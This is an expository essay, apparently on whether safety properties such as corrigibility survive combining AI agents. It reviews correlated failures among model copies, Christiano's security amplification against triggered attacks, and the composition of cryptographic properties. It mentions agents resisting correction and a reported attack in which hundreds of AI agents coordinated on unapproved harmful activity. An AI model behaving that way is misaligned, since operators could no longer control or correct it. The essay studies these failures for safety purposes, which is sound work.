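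The Hanoi puzzle comes close to this ideal because its steps are much alike. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps still had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong or badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, but Meyerson and colleagues describe correlated errors as an open problem. *LEAD* (2026) applies the same voting scheme to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of counters in a row must swap places. Some of its steps are much harder than others, and on those the model kept converging on the same wrong move however many votes it cast.

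### Do copies of a model fail together?

An average failure rate doesn't show this difference between steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing on every input, two copies that fail independently will both fail on 0.01% of inputs. But if the agent always fails on the same 1% of inputs and never on the others, both copies fail on 1% of inputs, and voting doesn't lower the failure rate.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit, and ordinary code scored each agent's work. The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was another copy of it, a smaller model from the same vendor,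 or a model from Google, with 6,000 missions for each pairing.

| Second agent | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, of missions where either did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% |
| Model from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% |

The two copies both failed on 36.3% of missions, whereas two independent agents with the failure rates in the top row would both have failed on 14.6%.

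Suppose each of two copies fails with probability p and both fail with probability x. At least one then fails with probability 2p − x, so the 90% overlap means that x/(2p − x) = 0.9, or x ≈ 0.95p. If each copy fails 1% of the time, both fail about 0.95% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. With three such copies, two or more would fail at least 0.95% of the time, so a majority vote would barely reduce the 1% error rate, whereas it would cut it to 0.03% if the copies were independent.

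This is an extrapolation, since the copies in the experiment failed almost 40% of missions. Holding the odds ratio fixed at about 784 (independence would give 1), instead of holding the overlap fixed, puts joint failure at about 0.70%. Overlap may also shrink as failures get rarer. In another run, which paired Mistral Small with the much stronger Grok 4.5, Grok failed only 1.7% of missions and the overlap was 29%. But those were different models, and Mistral Small also failed all 33 missions that Grok failed.

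Some of the overlap could arise because the second agent received the first one's bad work. However, when Bhardwaj and colleagues ran missions in which agents worked separately, copies that never saw each other's output still overlapped by 83% to 85%. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association in all three arrangements they tried, but choosing that model from a different vendor didn't consistently weaken it further. The same-vendor pair has the lowest overlap in the table mainly because the smaller model often failed on its own. The experiment used only one substitute of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of a model's identity from that of its ability or show whether vendors matter in general.

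Bhardwaj and colleagues are independent researchers, but other groups have found similar patterns with different methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model was right on 90.5% of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%.

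Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. Because of these shared failures, no method that selects one of the models' answers can get more than 94.8% of the problems right.

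Mixing models from different families seems the natural remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it helped little. They used the internal activity of 15 models to read off which claims each model accepted as true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

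p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the models' activity, it rose slightly. The formula also applies to rare failures. If two models each fail 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.26 means they fail together 0.27% of the time, 27 times as often as if their failures were independent.

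Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a program could compress their replies together. Groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups, a much smaller improvement than going from ε to ε².

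All these studies count ordinary mistakes, such as misapplying a refund policy. Incorrigible behaviour, where an agent resists correction, might be more or less correlated than mistakes are. Still, copies of one model share whatever dispositions their training produced, so it would be surprising if their misbehaviour were independent. Tieman and Markou point to a 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

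### Making bad inputs harder to find

A vote can't remove a weakness that every copy has, so Christiano's remedy for triggered failures, security amplification, changes the inputs the copies receive. It aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members, where an attack is a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with whoever it is talking to. Suppose the group can break every query into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one agent. Then no member receives an attack, and corrupting the group requires a more complex attack. Building a larger group out of such groups makes the simplest attack more complex again.

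One of his examples is an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, some nodes could each handle one word while others handle the grammar, so no node reads the whole phrase. The phrase could still turn up by accident in a message between nodes. He suggests the nodes vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't easily force any particular unusual phrase on them.

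Christiano defines a query's complexity by imagining that he is asked to pick a query at random and does so using a mix of strategies. If he picks query Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). In base 2, a query with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being picked has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, he picks a random query and then a random subquery that arises in answering it. A subquery is therefore likely to be picked, and so counts as simple, if many different queries lead to it. For example, "When did this happen?" could come up in deciding whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

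If every query has N subqueries, this strategy alone gives a subquery Q′ a probability of Σµ(Qᵢ)/(2N), where the sum runs over all the queries Qᵢ that lead to it. Q′ is therefore simpler than any parent that contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 subqueries per query, the threshold is 1/32, so Q′ is simpler than its parents if it has more than 32 equally likely ones. Since 32 is 2⁵, this means the subquery has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

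This requirement conflicts with what the hospital needed. Any 5 bits are enough, including the fact that the board must stay free to pause the move. "How can the hospital avoid those interruptions?" is also a simple query by this measure, because almost any project could lead to it. The measure tracks how often a query arises, which is a reasonable guide to whether testers would have seen it, but a common query can still be harmful to ask. Christiano was sure his definition was not the right one and expected someone to find a better one.

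The argument also needs the simplest queries, which the group can't break down any further, to be safe. Christiano proposes to check this by searching for attacks. Someone who generates a query every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Steering the search towards likely attacks might make it 10 to 1,000 times more effective, so a test equivalent to 10⁸ random queries is feasible. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) containing no attack and quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and didn't know at what point between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

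If a tester finds no attacks in 10⁸ random queries, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10⁸ queries are attacks. A computation that makes 10¹⁰ such queries could still encounter about 300 attacks. These would occur by chance, and reliability amplification might deal with them if each one is unlikely enough. An attacker who can influence which queries arise is a greater danger.

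The limit on complexity also restricts what the nodes can do. Christiano describes the result as an impoverished overseer that can respond only to the billion or so most common queries, and it is an open question whether a group of such overseers could become arbitrarily capable. The method doesn't address the weaknesses that distillation can introduce, and it assumes that a group is corrigible whenever its members are, which is the premise in dispute. In a note he later added to the proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. He didn't give the reason there.

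### What cryptographers can amplify

Cryptographers have proved that combining weak components can produce a strong one. A classic example is the XOR lemma, which goes back to work by Andrew Yao in 1982. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so one wrong guess flips the result. If an attacker can guess each of ten independent bits with 90% accuracy, the best guess at their XOR is right only about 55% of the time, and with 50 bits it is hardly better than tossing a coin. The difficult part is proving that something similar holds when the bits are unpredictable only because the attacker has limited computing power. Yao also showed how to strengthen a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If attackers can reverse a weak one on most inputs, Yao's method is to require them to reverse many independent instances at once.

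Applebaum, Bitansky and Geier (2026), in *Security Amplification via Robust Indistinguishability Combiners*, prove a more general result, that a broad class of combiners are automatically amplifiers. A combiner is a construction that takes several candidate schemes and is secure as long as enough of them are. An amplifier starts from schemes that are all slightly insecure and produces a secure one. In the simplest case, where one good candidate out of n is enough and each is within δ of an ideal version, the combined error is at most (2δ)ⁿ. Ten candidates with δ = 0.1 give an error of about one in ten million. They use the theorem to build the first amplifier for functional encryption, which lets a key holder learn only a chosen function of some encrypted data. The amplifier works from any constant error below 1, and it settles a question that researchers thought was settled until someone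 found a gap in the earlier proofs.

Unlike a tree, which one bad node can spoil, these constructions can make the whole safe with one good component. Nobody knows how to recombine answers to "Plan the move" with the protective effect of XOR. The theorem also relies on each candidate's distance from a precisely defined ideal, and corrigibility has no such definition. In the version for attackers with limited computing power, the combiner may query each candidate only once, with a query that doesn't depend on the other candidates' replies, but most subqueries in the hospital tree contained answers to earlier ones.

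The candidates must also fail independently, which cryptographers can arrange by generating a fresh random key for each. As an example of weak components that share a flaw, Applebaum and colleagues describe strings of bits that are random except that each begins with 0. The XOR of any number of these strings also begins with 0. Copies of one model can also share a flaw, and sampling again doesn't replace the model's weights the way generating a new key replaces the old one.

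## Which security properties survive composition in cryptography?

Voting and amplification deal with components that sometimes fail, but the hospital's plan went wrong even though every component did its job. Cryptographic protocols, the fixed procedures by which parties exchange messages, can have a similar problem. A protocol that is provably secure when it runs once can be insecure when it runs twice. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) lists several tasks, including encryption and key exchange, whose first definitions considered a single run and turned out to be too weak in larger systems.

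Cryptographers state exactly what a protocol must protect, so they can prove whether a property survives a given kind of composition. In sequential composition, each run starts after the previous one has ended. In parallel composition, the runs advance in step, so every run sends its first message before any sends its second. In concurrent composition, the runs overlap in any order, and an attacker may choose the order.

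### Proving something without revealing anything else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while giving away nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, explains it with a network of points joined by lines. The prover claims to have coloured every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring is easy to check but can be extremely hard to find. The proof repeats one short round many times:

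1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, for example turning all red points blue, and seals each point's colour in its own locked box.
2. The verifier picks a line.
3. The prover opens the two boxes at its ends.
4. The verifier rejects the proof if the two colours match.

In practice, the boxes are encrypted messages called commitments, which the prover can open later but can't alter. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line joins two points of the same colour, however the prover fills the boxes. In a network with 100 lines, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of catching a cheat in each round. The chance that a cheat escapes for 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An honest prover reveals very little, because the verifier sees only two different colours per round and the prover reshuffles the colours each time.

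Cryptographers make "reveals nothing else" precise by using a simulator, an efficient program that knows the statement but not the colouring and produces fake records of the conversation. If nobody can efficiently tell the fake records from real ones, the verifier could have produced everything it learned without the prover's help. The definition requires a simulator for every efficient strategy the verifier might follow, including dishonest ones.

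The simulator for the colouring proof puts a random colour in each box and lets the verifier pick a line. The colours at the line's two ends differ two times out of three, and the simulator then opens those two boxes. Otherwise it discards the attempt and restarts the round. The other boxes hold random colours rather than a valid colouring, but they stay locked.

### One run after another

The colouring proof is a sequence of 1,000 short proofs, so it depends on zero knowledge surviving repetition, which the original definition doesn't guarantee. *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Goldreich and Krawczyk, 1990) constructs a protocol that is zero-knowledge when it runs once but leaks information when it runs twice, and the proof needs no unproven assumptions.

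The protocol uses a set of special strings, which work like passwords. No efficient program can tell a password from a random string, or find one except by extraordinary luck. The prover, who has unlimited computing power, can do both. The verifier sends a random string. If it is a password, the prover reveals the answer to a problem too hard for the verifier to solve. If not, the prover sends back a randomly chosen password.

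This is harmless in a single run. The verifier can't produce a password, so it receives what looks like a random string, and a simulator can imitate that by generating one. But in the next run, the verifier can send the password it just received, and the prover will reveal the answer. Under the definition, the password is worthless because the verifier can do nothing with it alone, but the definition doesn't account for the prover accepting it in a later run.

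Cryptographers repair the definition by letting the verifier start with extra information, called auxiliary input. The simulator receives the same information and must produce convincing records whatever that information is. Goldreich and Oren proved that zero knowledge in this stronger sense survives sequential composition. In the second run, the record of the first is part of the verifier's auxiliary input, so the simulator for a single run can handle it, and the same holds for every later run. The password protocol fails the new definition even in a single run, because the auxiliary input might include a password. Almost all known zero-knowledge proofs have the stronger property, according to Goldreich.

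*Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (Birrell and Vadhan, 2009) studies efficient provers, which are more realistic than provers with unlimited computing power. It shows that with an efficient prover, the original definition of zero knowledge survives any fixed number of sequential runs on the same statement. The simulator for each run builds on the simulator for the earlier runs, so its running time may grow too fast if the number of runs increases with the size of the problem. The paper leaves that case open.

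The result also depends on who tries to tell the fake records from the real ones. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, some protocols fail after two runs, even with an efficient prover, if this judge knows the statement but lacks the prover's private information. In the counterexample, that information includes a short description of the password set, which lets the prover recognise passwords quickly. A judge without the description can accept a fake record that the prover would recognise as wrong in the next run.

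### Two sessions at once

To save time, the prover could send all 1,000 sets of boxes at once instead of running the rounds in sequence. The verifier would then name a line in each set, and the prover would open all the chosen boxes together. This makes the simulator impractical. In sequence, it needs about 1.5 attempts per round, or 1,500 in total. In parallel, all 1,000 guesses have to succeed together, which happens with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷⁶.

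The failure of one simulator doesn't prove that the verifier learns anything, but Goldreich and Krawczyk also found a definite leak, using two protocols and 2ⁿ numbered sets of passwords. In the challenge protocol, the prover names a random set and reveals the hard answer if the verifier replies with a password from that set. In the dispenser protocol, the verifier names a set and the prover sends a password from it. Each protocol is zero-knowledge by itself, even when the verifier has auxiliary input, because that input can cover only a tiny fraction of the sets.

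When the two protocols run in parallel, the verifier copies the number from the challenge protocol into the dispenser and answers the challenge with the password it receives. This doesn't work if the protocols run in sequence. If the challenge comes first, it has ended before the verifier can get the password, and if the dispenser comes first, the verifier doesn't yet know which set to name. Auxiliary input covers what a verifier knows when a session begins, but here the useful information arrives during the session.

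Goldreich gives a more practical example, based on a natural way for members of a group to identify one another. A member, P, shares a secret function f with her friends, and outsiders can't predict its values. Anyone can open a session with P in one of two modes:

- *P tests the caller.* P sends a random string α. The caller must reply with a string β of their own choice and the value f(αβ), where αβ is the two strings joined together. If the value is right, P hands over a secret.
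- *The caller tests P.* The caller sends a string α. P picks a random β and replies with β and f(αβ).

An outsider gains nothing from either mode alone. When P tests the caller, the outsider has to guess f(αβ), and if the value is 128 bits long, the guess is right once in 2¹²⁸ tries. When the caller tests P, the reply looks like two random strings. Both modes are zero-knowledge even with auxiliary input, yet an outsider can get the secret by opening two sessions at once:

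1. In session one, the outsider asks to be tested, and P sends α.
2. In session two, the outsider offers to test P and sends her the same α.
3. P replies in session two with β and f(αβ).
4. The outsider copies this reply into session one. P checks it, finds it correct and hands over the secret.

In this relay attack, the outsider learns nothing about f and only passes messages along, so P in effect answers her own challenge. She could try to prevent it by flipping every bit of α in session two before applying f, so that a copied reply no longer fits session one. But the outsider can flip the bits first. If P's challenge is 1010, the outsider sends 0101, P flips it back to 1010, and the reply fits again. Goldreich uses the modified protocol to show that attackers can do more than copy messages, so a defence against copying doesn't make the protocol secure.

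P does nothing here that an ordinary computer couldn't do, so requiring the prover to be efficient doesn't prevent the problem. Birrell and Vadhan built another example from key agreement, in which two parties exchange public messages and end up with a shared secret key. In their protocol, a prover who knows one party's private choices gives the key to anyone who proves that they also know one party's choices. A cheating verifier opens two sessions and relays one prover's proof to the other, who then gives the verifier the key.

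These counterexamples show that zero knowledge doesn't survive parallel composition in general, but Goldreich describes protocols that can prove any statement with an efficiently checkable proof and remain secure when many copies run in parallel or even concurrently. Establishing which protocols are safe has been harder. One common method uses a "black-box" simulator, which runs the verifier's program without looking at its code. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that this method can't show that a three-message proof with a negligible chance of cheating is zero-knowledge, unless the verifier could have decided the statement efficiently alone. Their result applies to the parallel version of the colouring proof, which has three messages.

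For about 15 years, every known simulator was black-box, and cryptographers mistook the limits of black-box simulators for limits of zero knowledge itself. Then Boaz Barak built a protocol whose simulator uses the verifier's code and does things that no black-box simulator can. His protocol needs only a constant number of messages and stays secure when copies of it run concurrently, provided the number of copies is fixed in advance.

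The number of copies matters for other protocols too. Pass, Tseng and Wikström (2011), in *On the Composition of Public-Coin Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, studied protocols in which the verifier sends only the results of coin tosses. With black-box simulators, such protocols can't withstand an unlimited number of parallel runs unless the statements are easy to decide, but one can be designed to withstand any number of concurrent runs fixed in advance. *Lower Bounds for Zero-knowledge on the Internet* shows that a protocol that survives parallel runs may still fail when sessions overlap irregularly. The researchers had first expected protocols that survive parallel runs to survive irregular overlap as well.

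### A weaker property that composes

In 1990 Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir proposed a weaker requirement for proofs. A witness is the private information that shows a statement to be true, such as a valid colouring of the network. Many statements have several witnesses. A proof is witness indistinguishable if the verifier can't tell which witness the prover used.

Every zero-knowledge proof is witness indistinguishable, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the statement that a certain large number is the product of two primes has only one witness, the pair of primes, so a prover who announces them still satisfies the definition of witness indistinguishability. The property is useful only when the statement has at least two witnesses and it matters which one the prover holds.

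Witness indistinguishability survives any concurrent composition as long as the prover is efficient. Consider a prover that runs 1,000 sessions at once and can use either witness w₁ or witness w₂ in each. If the sessions are switched from w₁ to w₂ one at a time, an attacker who can distinguish all w₁ from all w₂ must be able to detect at least one of the 1,000 switches. But then somebody who knew both witnesses could run the other 999 sessions and use the attacker to break the remaining one, which would contradict the protocol's security in a single session. The attacker's total advantage is at most the sum of its advantages in detecting each switch, so if no attacker can beat chance by more than one in a billion in one session, none can beat it by more than one in a million across 1,000.

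This argument works because witness indistinguishability compares two things an honest prover could do, so an attacker can run all the other sessions itself. Zero knowledge instead compares a real session with a simulated one, and the usual simulator repeatedly discards failed attempts and restarts the verifier. Restarting a verifier that is in the middle of other sessions disturbs those sessions too.

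Cryptographers can also build zero knowledge from the weaker property, witness indistinguishability, using a method devised by Feige, Dror Lapidot and Shamir. Goldreich illustrates it with a generator that stretches an n-bit seed into 2n bits. The prover and verifier first choose a random 2n-bit string together. The prover then gives a witness-indistinguishable proof that either the original statement is true or the string came from the generator. There are only 2ⁿ seeds but 2²ⁿ possible strings, so the chance that the generator could have produced a random string is at most 1 in 2ⁿ. In a real conversation, the proof is therefore convincing evidence for the original statement. A simulator, however, can fake the first step by generating the string from a seed it knows, then use that seed as its witness. The verifier can't tell which witness the simulator used, so the fake conversation looks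 real.

When a property doesn't compose, it can be worth looking for a weaker version that does, and this may apply to corrigibility too. The weaker version still has to protect something useful, and witness indistinguishability does that only when the designer makes sure a second witness exists.

### Secret inputs and public outputs

In computer security, researchers made one property compose by making it stricter. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for systems that handle both secret and public information. It requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. One can test it by deleting all the secret inputs from a run and checking whether the public outputs stay the same.

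This test works for systems that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. Many real systems don't, for instance because the timing of their messages varies, so Daryl McCullough considered a generalised form. For any possible run of the system and any change to its secret inputs, there must be another possible run with the new secret inputs and the same public events, although its secret outputs may differ. Someone who sees only the public events therefore can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

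In *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988), McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy this condition while the combined system doesn't. In his example, machines A and B each count the secret messages they send and receive, and can send secret messages at unpredictable times. At some point, A issues a public stop signal and then announces whether its count is odd or even. B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal from outside instead of issuing it.

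Neither machine reveals anything on its own. One more secret message to A changes its count from even to odd, but A might also have sent one more message itself before stopping, which would make the count even again. Either announcement is therefore possible whatever the secret inputs were, and the same is true of B.

The two machines can be connected so that all of A's secret messages go to B, all of B's go to A, and A's stop signal reaches both. A still receives secret messages from outside. Every message between the machines adds one to both counts, while a message from outside adds one only to A's. If five messages pass between them and one comes from outside, A counts six and announces "even", and B counts five and announces "odd". The announcements differ whenever the number of outside messages is odd. Anyone who compares them therefore learns whether that number is odd, which neither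 announcement reveals alone. Each machine's security depended on its being able to send an extra message unnoticed, which is no longer possible because the other machine counts that message too.

McCullough's stricter property, restrictiveness, accounts for timing. Suppose a secret message arrives and a public input follows immediately. The system must still be able to keep its public behaviour the same, changing its secret outputs only after the public input. B fails this requirement. If a secret message arrives just before the stop signal, B has no time to send another and correct its count. McCullough proved that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system.

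Composability therefore doesn't simply increase or decrease with strictness. Restrictiveness and auxiliary-input zero knowledge compose because their definitions allow for what the rest of the system may do, such as sending a signal at an awkward moment or supplying information from an earlier run. Witness indistinguishability composes without this allowance, because an attacker who can run the other sessions learns nothing new from them. Canetti's universal composability goes further by letting the rest of the system interact with an attacker throughout the protocol.

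### Privacy that wears away at a known rate

Differential privacy also composes, but the guarantee weakens with each use. Organisations that publish statistics about people, such as the number of patients with a certain disease, can add random noise to hide any one person's contribution. A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.01, the factor is about 1.01, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a published result about whether a particular person is in the data. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, lets the probability exceed this limit by a small amount δ.

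Repeated publication weakens the protection because the noise averages out. With ε = 0.01, a count published using one standard method has a typical error of about 141 people. If an agency publishes the same count 1,000 times with fresh noise, the average has a typical error of only about 4.5 people.

The simplest composition theorem adds up the losses. If each publication can change the odds by at most a factor of e^ε, then k publications can change them by at most a factor of e^(kε). In the looser version, the δs add up too, so k steps at (ε, δ) give at most (kε, kδ). These bounds hold even when someone chooses each new question after seeing the earlier answers. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) note in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that some methods do lose this much, so a smaller ε is generally impossible without accepting some extra δ.

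Accepting a little extra δ helps a great deal over many steps. Each publication moves the odds by at most a factor of e^ε, but some results count as evidence that a person is in the data and others as evidence that they aren't, so these movements partly cancel. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this to prove the advanced composition theorem. As *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) states it, k steps at (ε, δ) together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differential privacy, where δ′ is the extra probability one chooses to accept and

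ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term allows for an unlucky run of results that all point the same way, and it grows with the square root of k. The second term covers the average loss per step, which is roughly ε² when ε is small.

For 1,000 publications with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, simple addition gives a total ε of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which would allow the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000 and protects hardly anyone. With δ′ set to one in a million, the first term of the advanced bound is √(2,000 × 13.8) × 0.01 ≈ 1.66 and the second is 10 × 0.01005 ≈ 0.10. Their total, about 1.76, limits the change to a factor of about 5.8, apart from the one-in-a-million allowance.

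With few publications, simple addition gives the better bound. For ten publications, it gives 0.10, while the advanced theorem gives about 0.17. With these numbers, the advanced theorem gives the better bound beyond about 28 publications.

The advanced bound isn't exact either. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found the best possible bound for repeated steps with the same parameters. In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), Murtagh and Vadhan found that the advanced bound overstates the loss by about 30–40% compared with the best possible one. That would put the true total for the 1,000 publications at around 1.3. More recent work, reviewed in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026), obtains even tighter bounds when each step is known to satisfy more than one privacy condition.

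An agency can therefore set a privacy budget in advance and stop publishing when the budget runs out. To do this, it has to count every publication that uses the same people's records, including those by other organisations. The theorem gives the total loss only for the publications counted, so the agency can't use it to detect any it missed.

The table summarises how these properties behave. "No" means that at least one counterexample exists, although particular systems may still be safe.

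| Property | Kind of composition | Does it survive? | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge, original definition | Sequential | No | Allowing auxiliary input |
| Zero knowledge, original definition, efficient prover | Fixed number of sequential runs on one statement | Yes, if the judge knows as much as the prover | No repair needed |
| Zero knowledge with auxiliary input | Sequential | Yes | No repair needed |
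| Zero knowledge with auxiliary input | Parallel or concurrent | No | Specially designed protocols, or the weaker property of witness indistinguishability |
| Witness indistinguishability, efficient prover | Parallel or concurrent | Yes | No repair needed |
| Generalised noninterference | Connecting two systems | No | The stricter property of restrictiveness |
| Restrictiveness | Connecting two systems | Yes | No repair needed |
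| Differential privacy | k steps on the same data, each chosen after seeing earlier results | Yes, with a total loss of at most kε | Advanced composition gives a smaller bound over many steps, for a small extra δ |

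## How does universal composability guarantee security in any context?

The protocols failed under composition because their security definitions left out something the rest of the system could do. One remedy is to add each danger to the definition, first two simultaneous sessions, then many, then sessions of some other protocol. Canetti objects that such definitions keep growing and still cover only the situations their authors had in mind. His framework, universal composability, analyses a single run of a protocol connected to an arbitrary program that represents everything outside it. A protocol proved secure this way stays secure inside any larger system that meets the theorem's conditions, even one that nobody had thought of when the designers wrote the proof.

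### Comparing a protocol with a trusted party

In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson judged a protocol's security by asking whether it was as good as having a perfectly trustworthy party do the whole job. A designer could instead define security by listing properties, such as secrecy and fairness, but the list might be incomplete.

Suppose a city invites sealed bids for a building contract. Alice and Bob each submit one, and an auctioneer opens them on Friday. Canetti's version of the comparison has five elements:

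- The *real protocol* consists of the programs that Alice, Bob and the auctioneer run and the messages they exchange.
- The *ideal functionality* is the imagined trusted party, here something like a clerk with a safe. Participants hand it their inputs, and it hands back their outputs.
- The *adversary* attacks the real protocol. It can read the messages, decide when they arrive and take control of some participants.
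- The *simulator* attacks the ideal version. It has to reproduce whatever the adversary does, using only what the functionality lets it see and influence.
- The *environment* is everything outside the protocol. It chooses the participants' inputs, sees their outputs and talks to the adversary or the simulator throughout. At the end it outputs 1 or 0, which amounts to a guess about whether it has been dealing with the real protocol or the ideal one.

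A protocol π securely realises a functionality F if, for every adversary A, there is a simulator S such that, for every environment E, the difference

|Pr[E outputs 1 with π and A] − Pr[E outputs 1 with F and S]|

is negligible. This difference is the environment's advantage. "Negligible" means that as the security parameter k (for instance, the length of a key) increases, the advantage shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power. An advantage of 1/2ᵏ is negligible.

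The definition implies that an attacker can achieve nothing against the protocol that it couldn't also achieve against the trusted party. If the real protocol leaked Alice's bid, the adversary could report the bid to the environment, which chose it and could therefore check the report. The simulator could only guess the bid, and that difference would let the environment tell the real protocol from the trusted party.

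The guarantee covers only what the functionality specifies. Designers often make the functionality imperfect on purpose, for example by letting the adversary learn a message's length or delay its delivery. The protocol may then also reveal the length or allow the delay. If the designer forgets a requirement, a protocol can meet the definition without satisfying that requirement.

In Canetti's 2000 definition, the environment in effect acts only twice, supplying inputs at the start and collecting outputs at the end. That definition guarantees secure composition only if no two protocols run at the same time. In the newer definition, the environment can exchange information with the adversary after every message, as an attacker working on several sessions at once would.

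This makes simulation much harder, because the simulator can't restart the environment, which stands for the rest of the world, the way a zero-knowledge simulator restarts the verifier. However, a proof only needs a simulator for a "dummy" adversary that passes messages between the environment and the protocol, because the environment can carry out any cleverer attack through it.

### A sealed bid

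The digital counterpart of a sealed bid is a commitment, which the colouring proof used for its locked boxes. Canetti and Fischlin, in *Universally Composable Commitments*, describe an ideal functionality that works like an envelope:

1. Alice sends it a value x. It records x and tells the auctioneer and the adversary that she has committed, without revealing x. It ignores any later attempt by Alice to commit to something else.
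2. When Alice asks it to open the commitment, it sends x to the auctioneer and the adversary.

Their version holds a single bit, so a bid of up to 1,048,575 dollars takes 20 envelopes.

Under older definitions, a commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can read x early, and binding, so that Alice can't change x later. A protocol can have both properties and still fail. Suppose Alice sends her commitment over a public network, and Bob copies it and submits it as his own. On Friday, Alice reveals the information that opens her commitment, and Bob repeats it to open his. Bob never saw her bid early and neither of them changed a bid, yet he has matched her price without working out what the job would cost. If the city settles ties by lot, he has an even chance of beating her.

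An environment can detect this. It picks Alice's bid at random from the 1,048,576 possibilities, has the adversary copy her commitment on Bob's behalf, and waits for the auctioneer to acknowledge both bids before it tells Alice to open hers. It outputs 1 if the two bids match, which they always do in the real protocol. In the ideal version, the simulator has to give the functionality a number for Bob before it has any information about Alice's, so the bids match about once in a million tries. The environment's advantage is almost 1, so the protocol does not meet the definition.

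Universal composability rules out copying without listing it as a separate property, because the functionality has no command for submitting someone else's envelope. Any protocol that allows copying therefore differs from the functionality in a way that some environment can observe. One of Canetti and Fischlin's protocols prevents copying by encrypting the sender's identity as part of the commitment. A copy of Alice's message can then be opened only as Alice's commitment, provided the network reliably identifies who sent each message.

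### Replacing the envelopes one at a time

Suppose an auction protocol, ρ, uses the ideal functionality F for every sealed envelope, and another protocol, π, securely realises F. The designers then replace every call to F with a run of π. By the composition theorem, for every adversary attacking the new auction, there is a simulator attacking the original such that no environment can tell the two cases apart with more than a negligible advantage. So if the original auction securely realises an ideal auction, the new one does too.

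The theorem covers protocols run in sequence, in parallel or concurrently, because a calling protocol can start the runs in any of these patterns. It also covers attacks that combine information from several runs, turning each into an attack on the auction with ideal envelopes, plus a separate attack on each commitment.

The proof replaces the auction's t ideal envelopes with real commitments one by one. Let Hᵢ be the version in which the first i envelopes are real commitments and the rest are ideal, so that all are ideal in H₀ and all are real in Hₜ. In each version, the simulator for a single commitment handles every envelope that is still ideal.

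If some environment can tell H₀ from Hₜ with advantage ε, then at least one of the t steps between them contributes ε/t or more. The two auctions on either side of that step differ in only one envelope. We can build a new environment that runs the old environment, the auction program and the other t − 1 envelopes inside itself, and connects the remaining place to an outside system, which is either a real commitment or an ideal envelope. This new environment can tell a single commitment from a single envelope with advantage at least ε/t. If π securely realises F, that advantage must be negligible, so ε is negligible too.

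The same kind of argument showed that witness indistinguishability still holds under concurrent runs. It works here because the definition covers every environment, including one that contains the rest of the auction.

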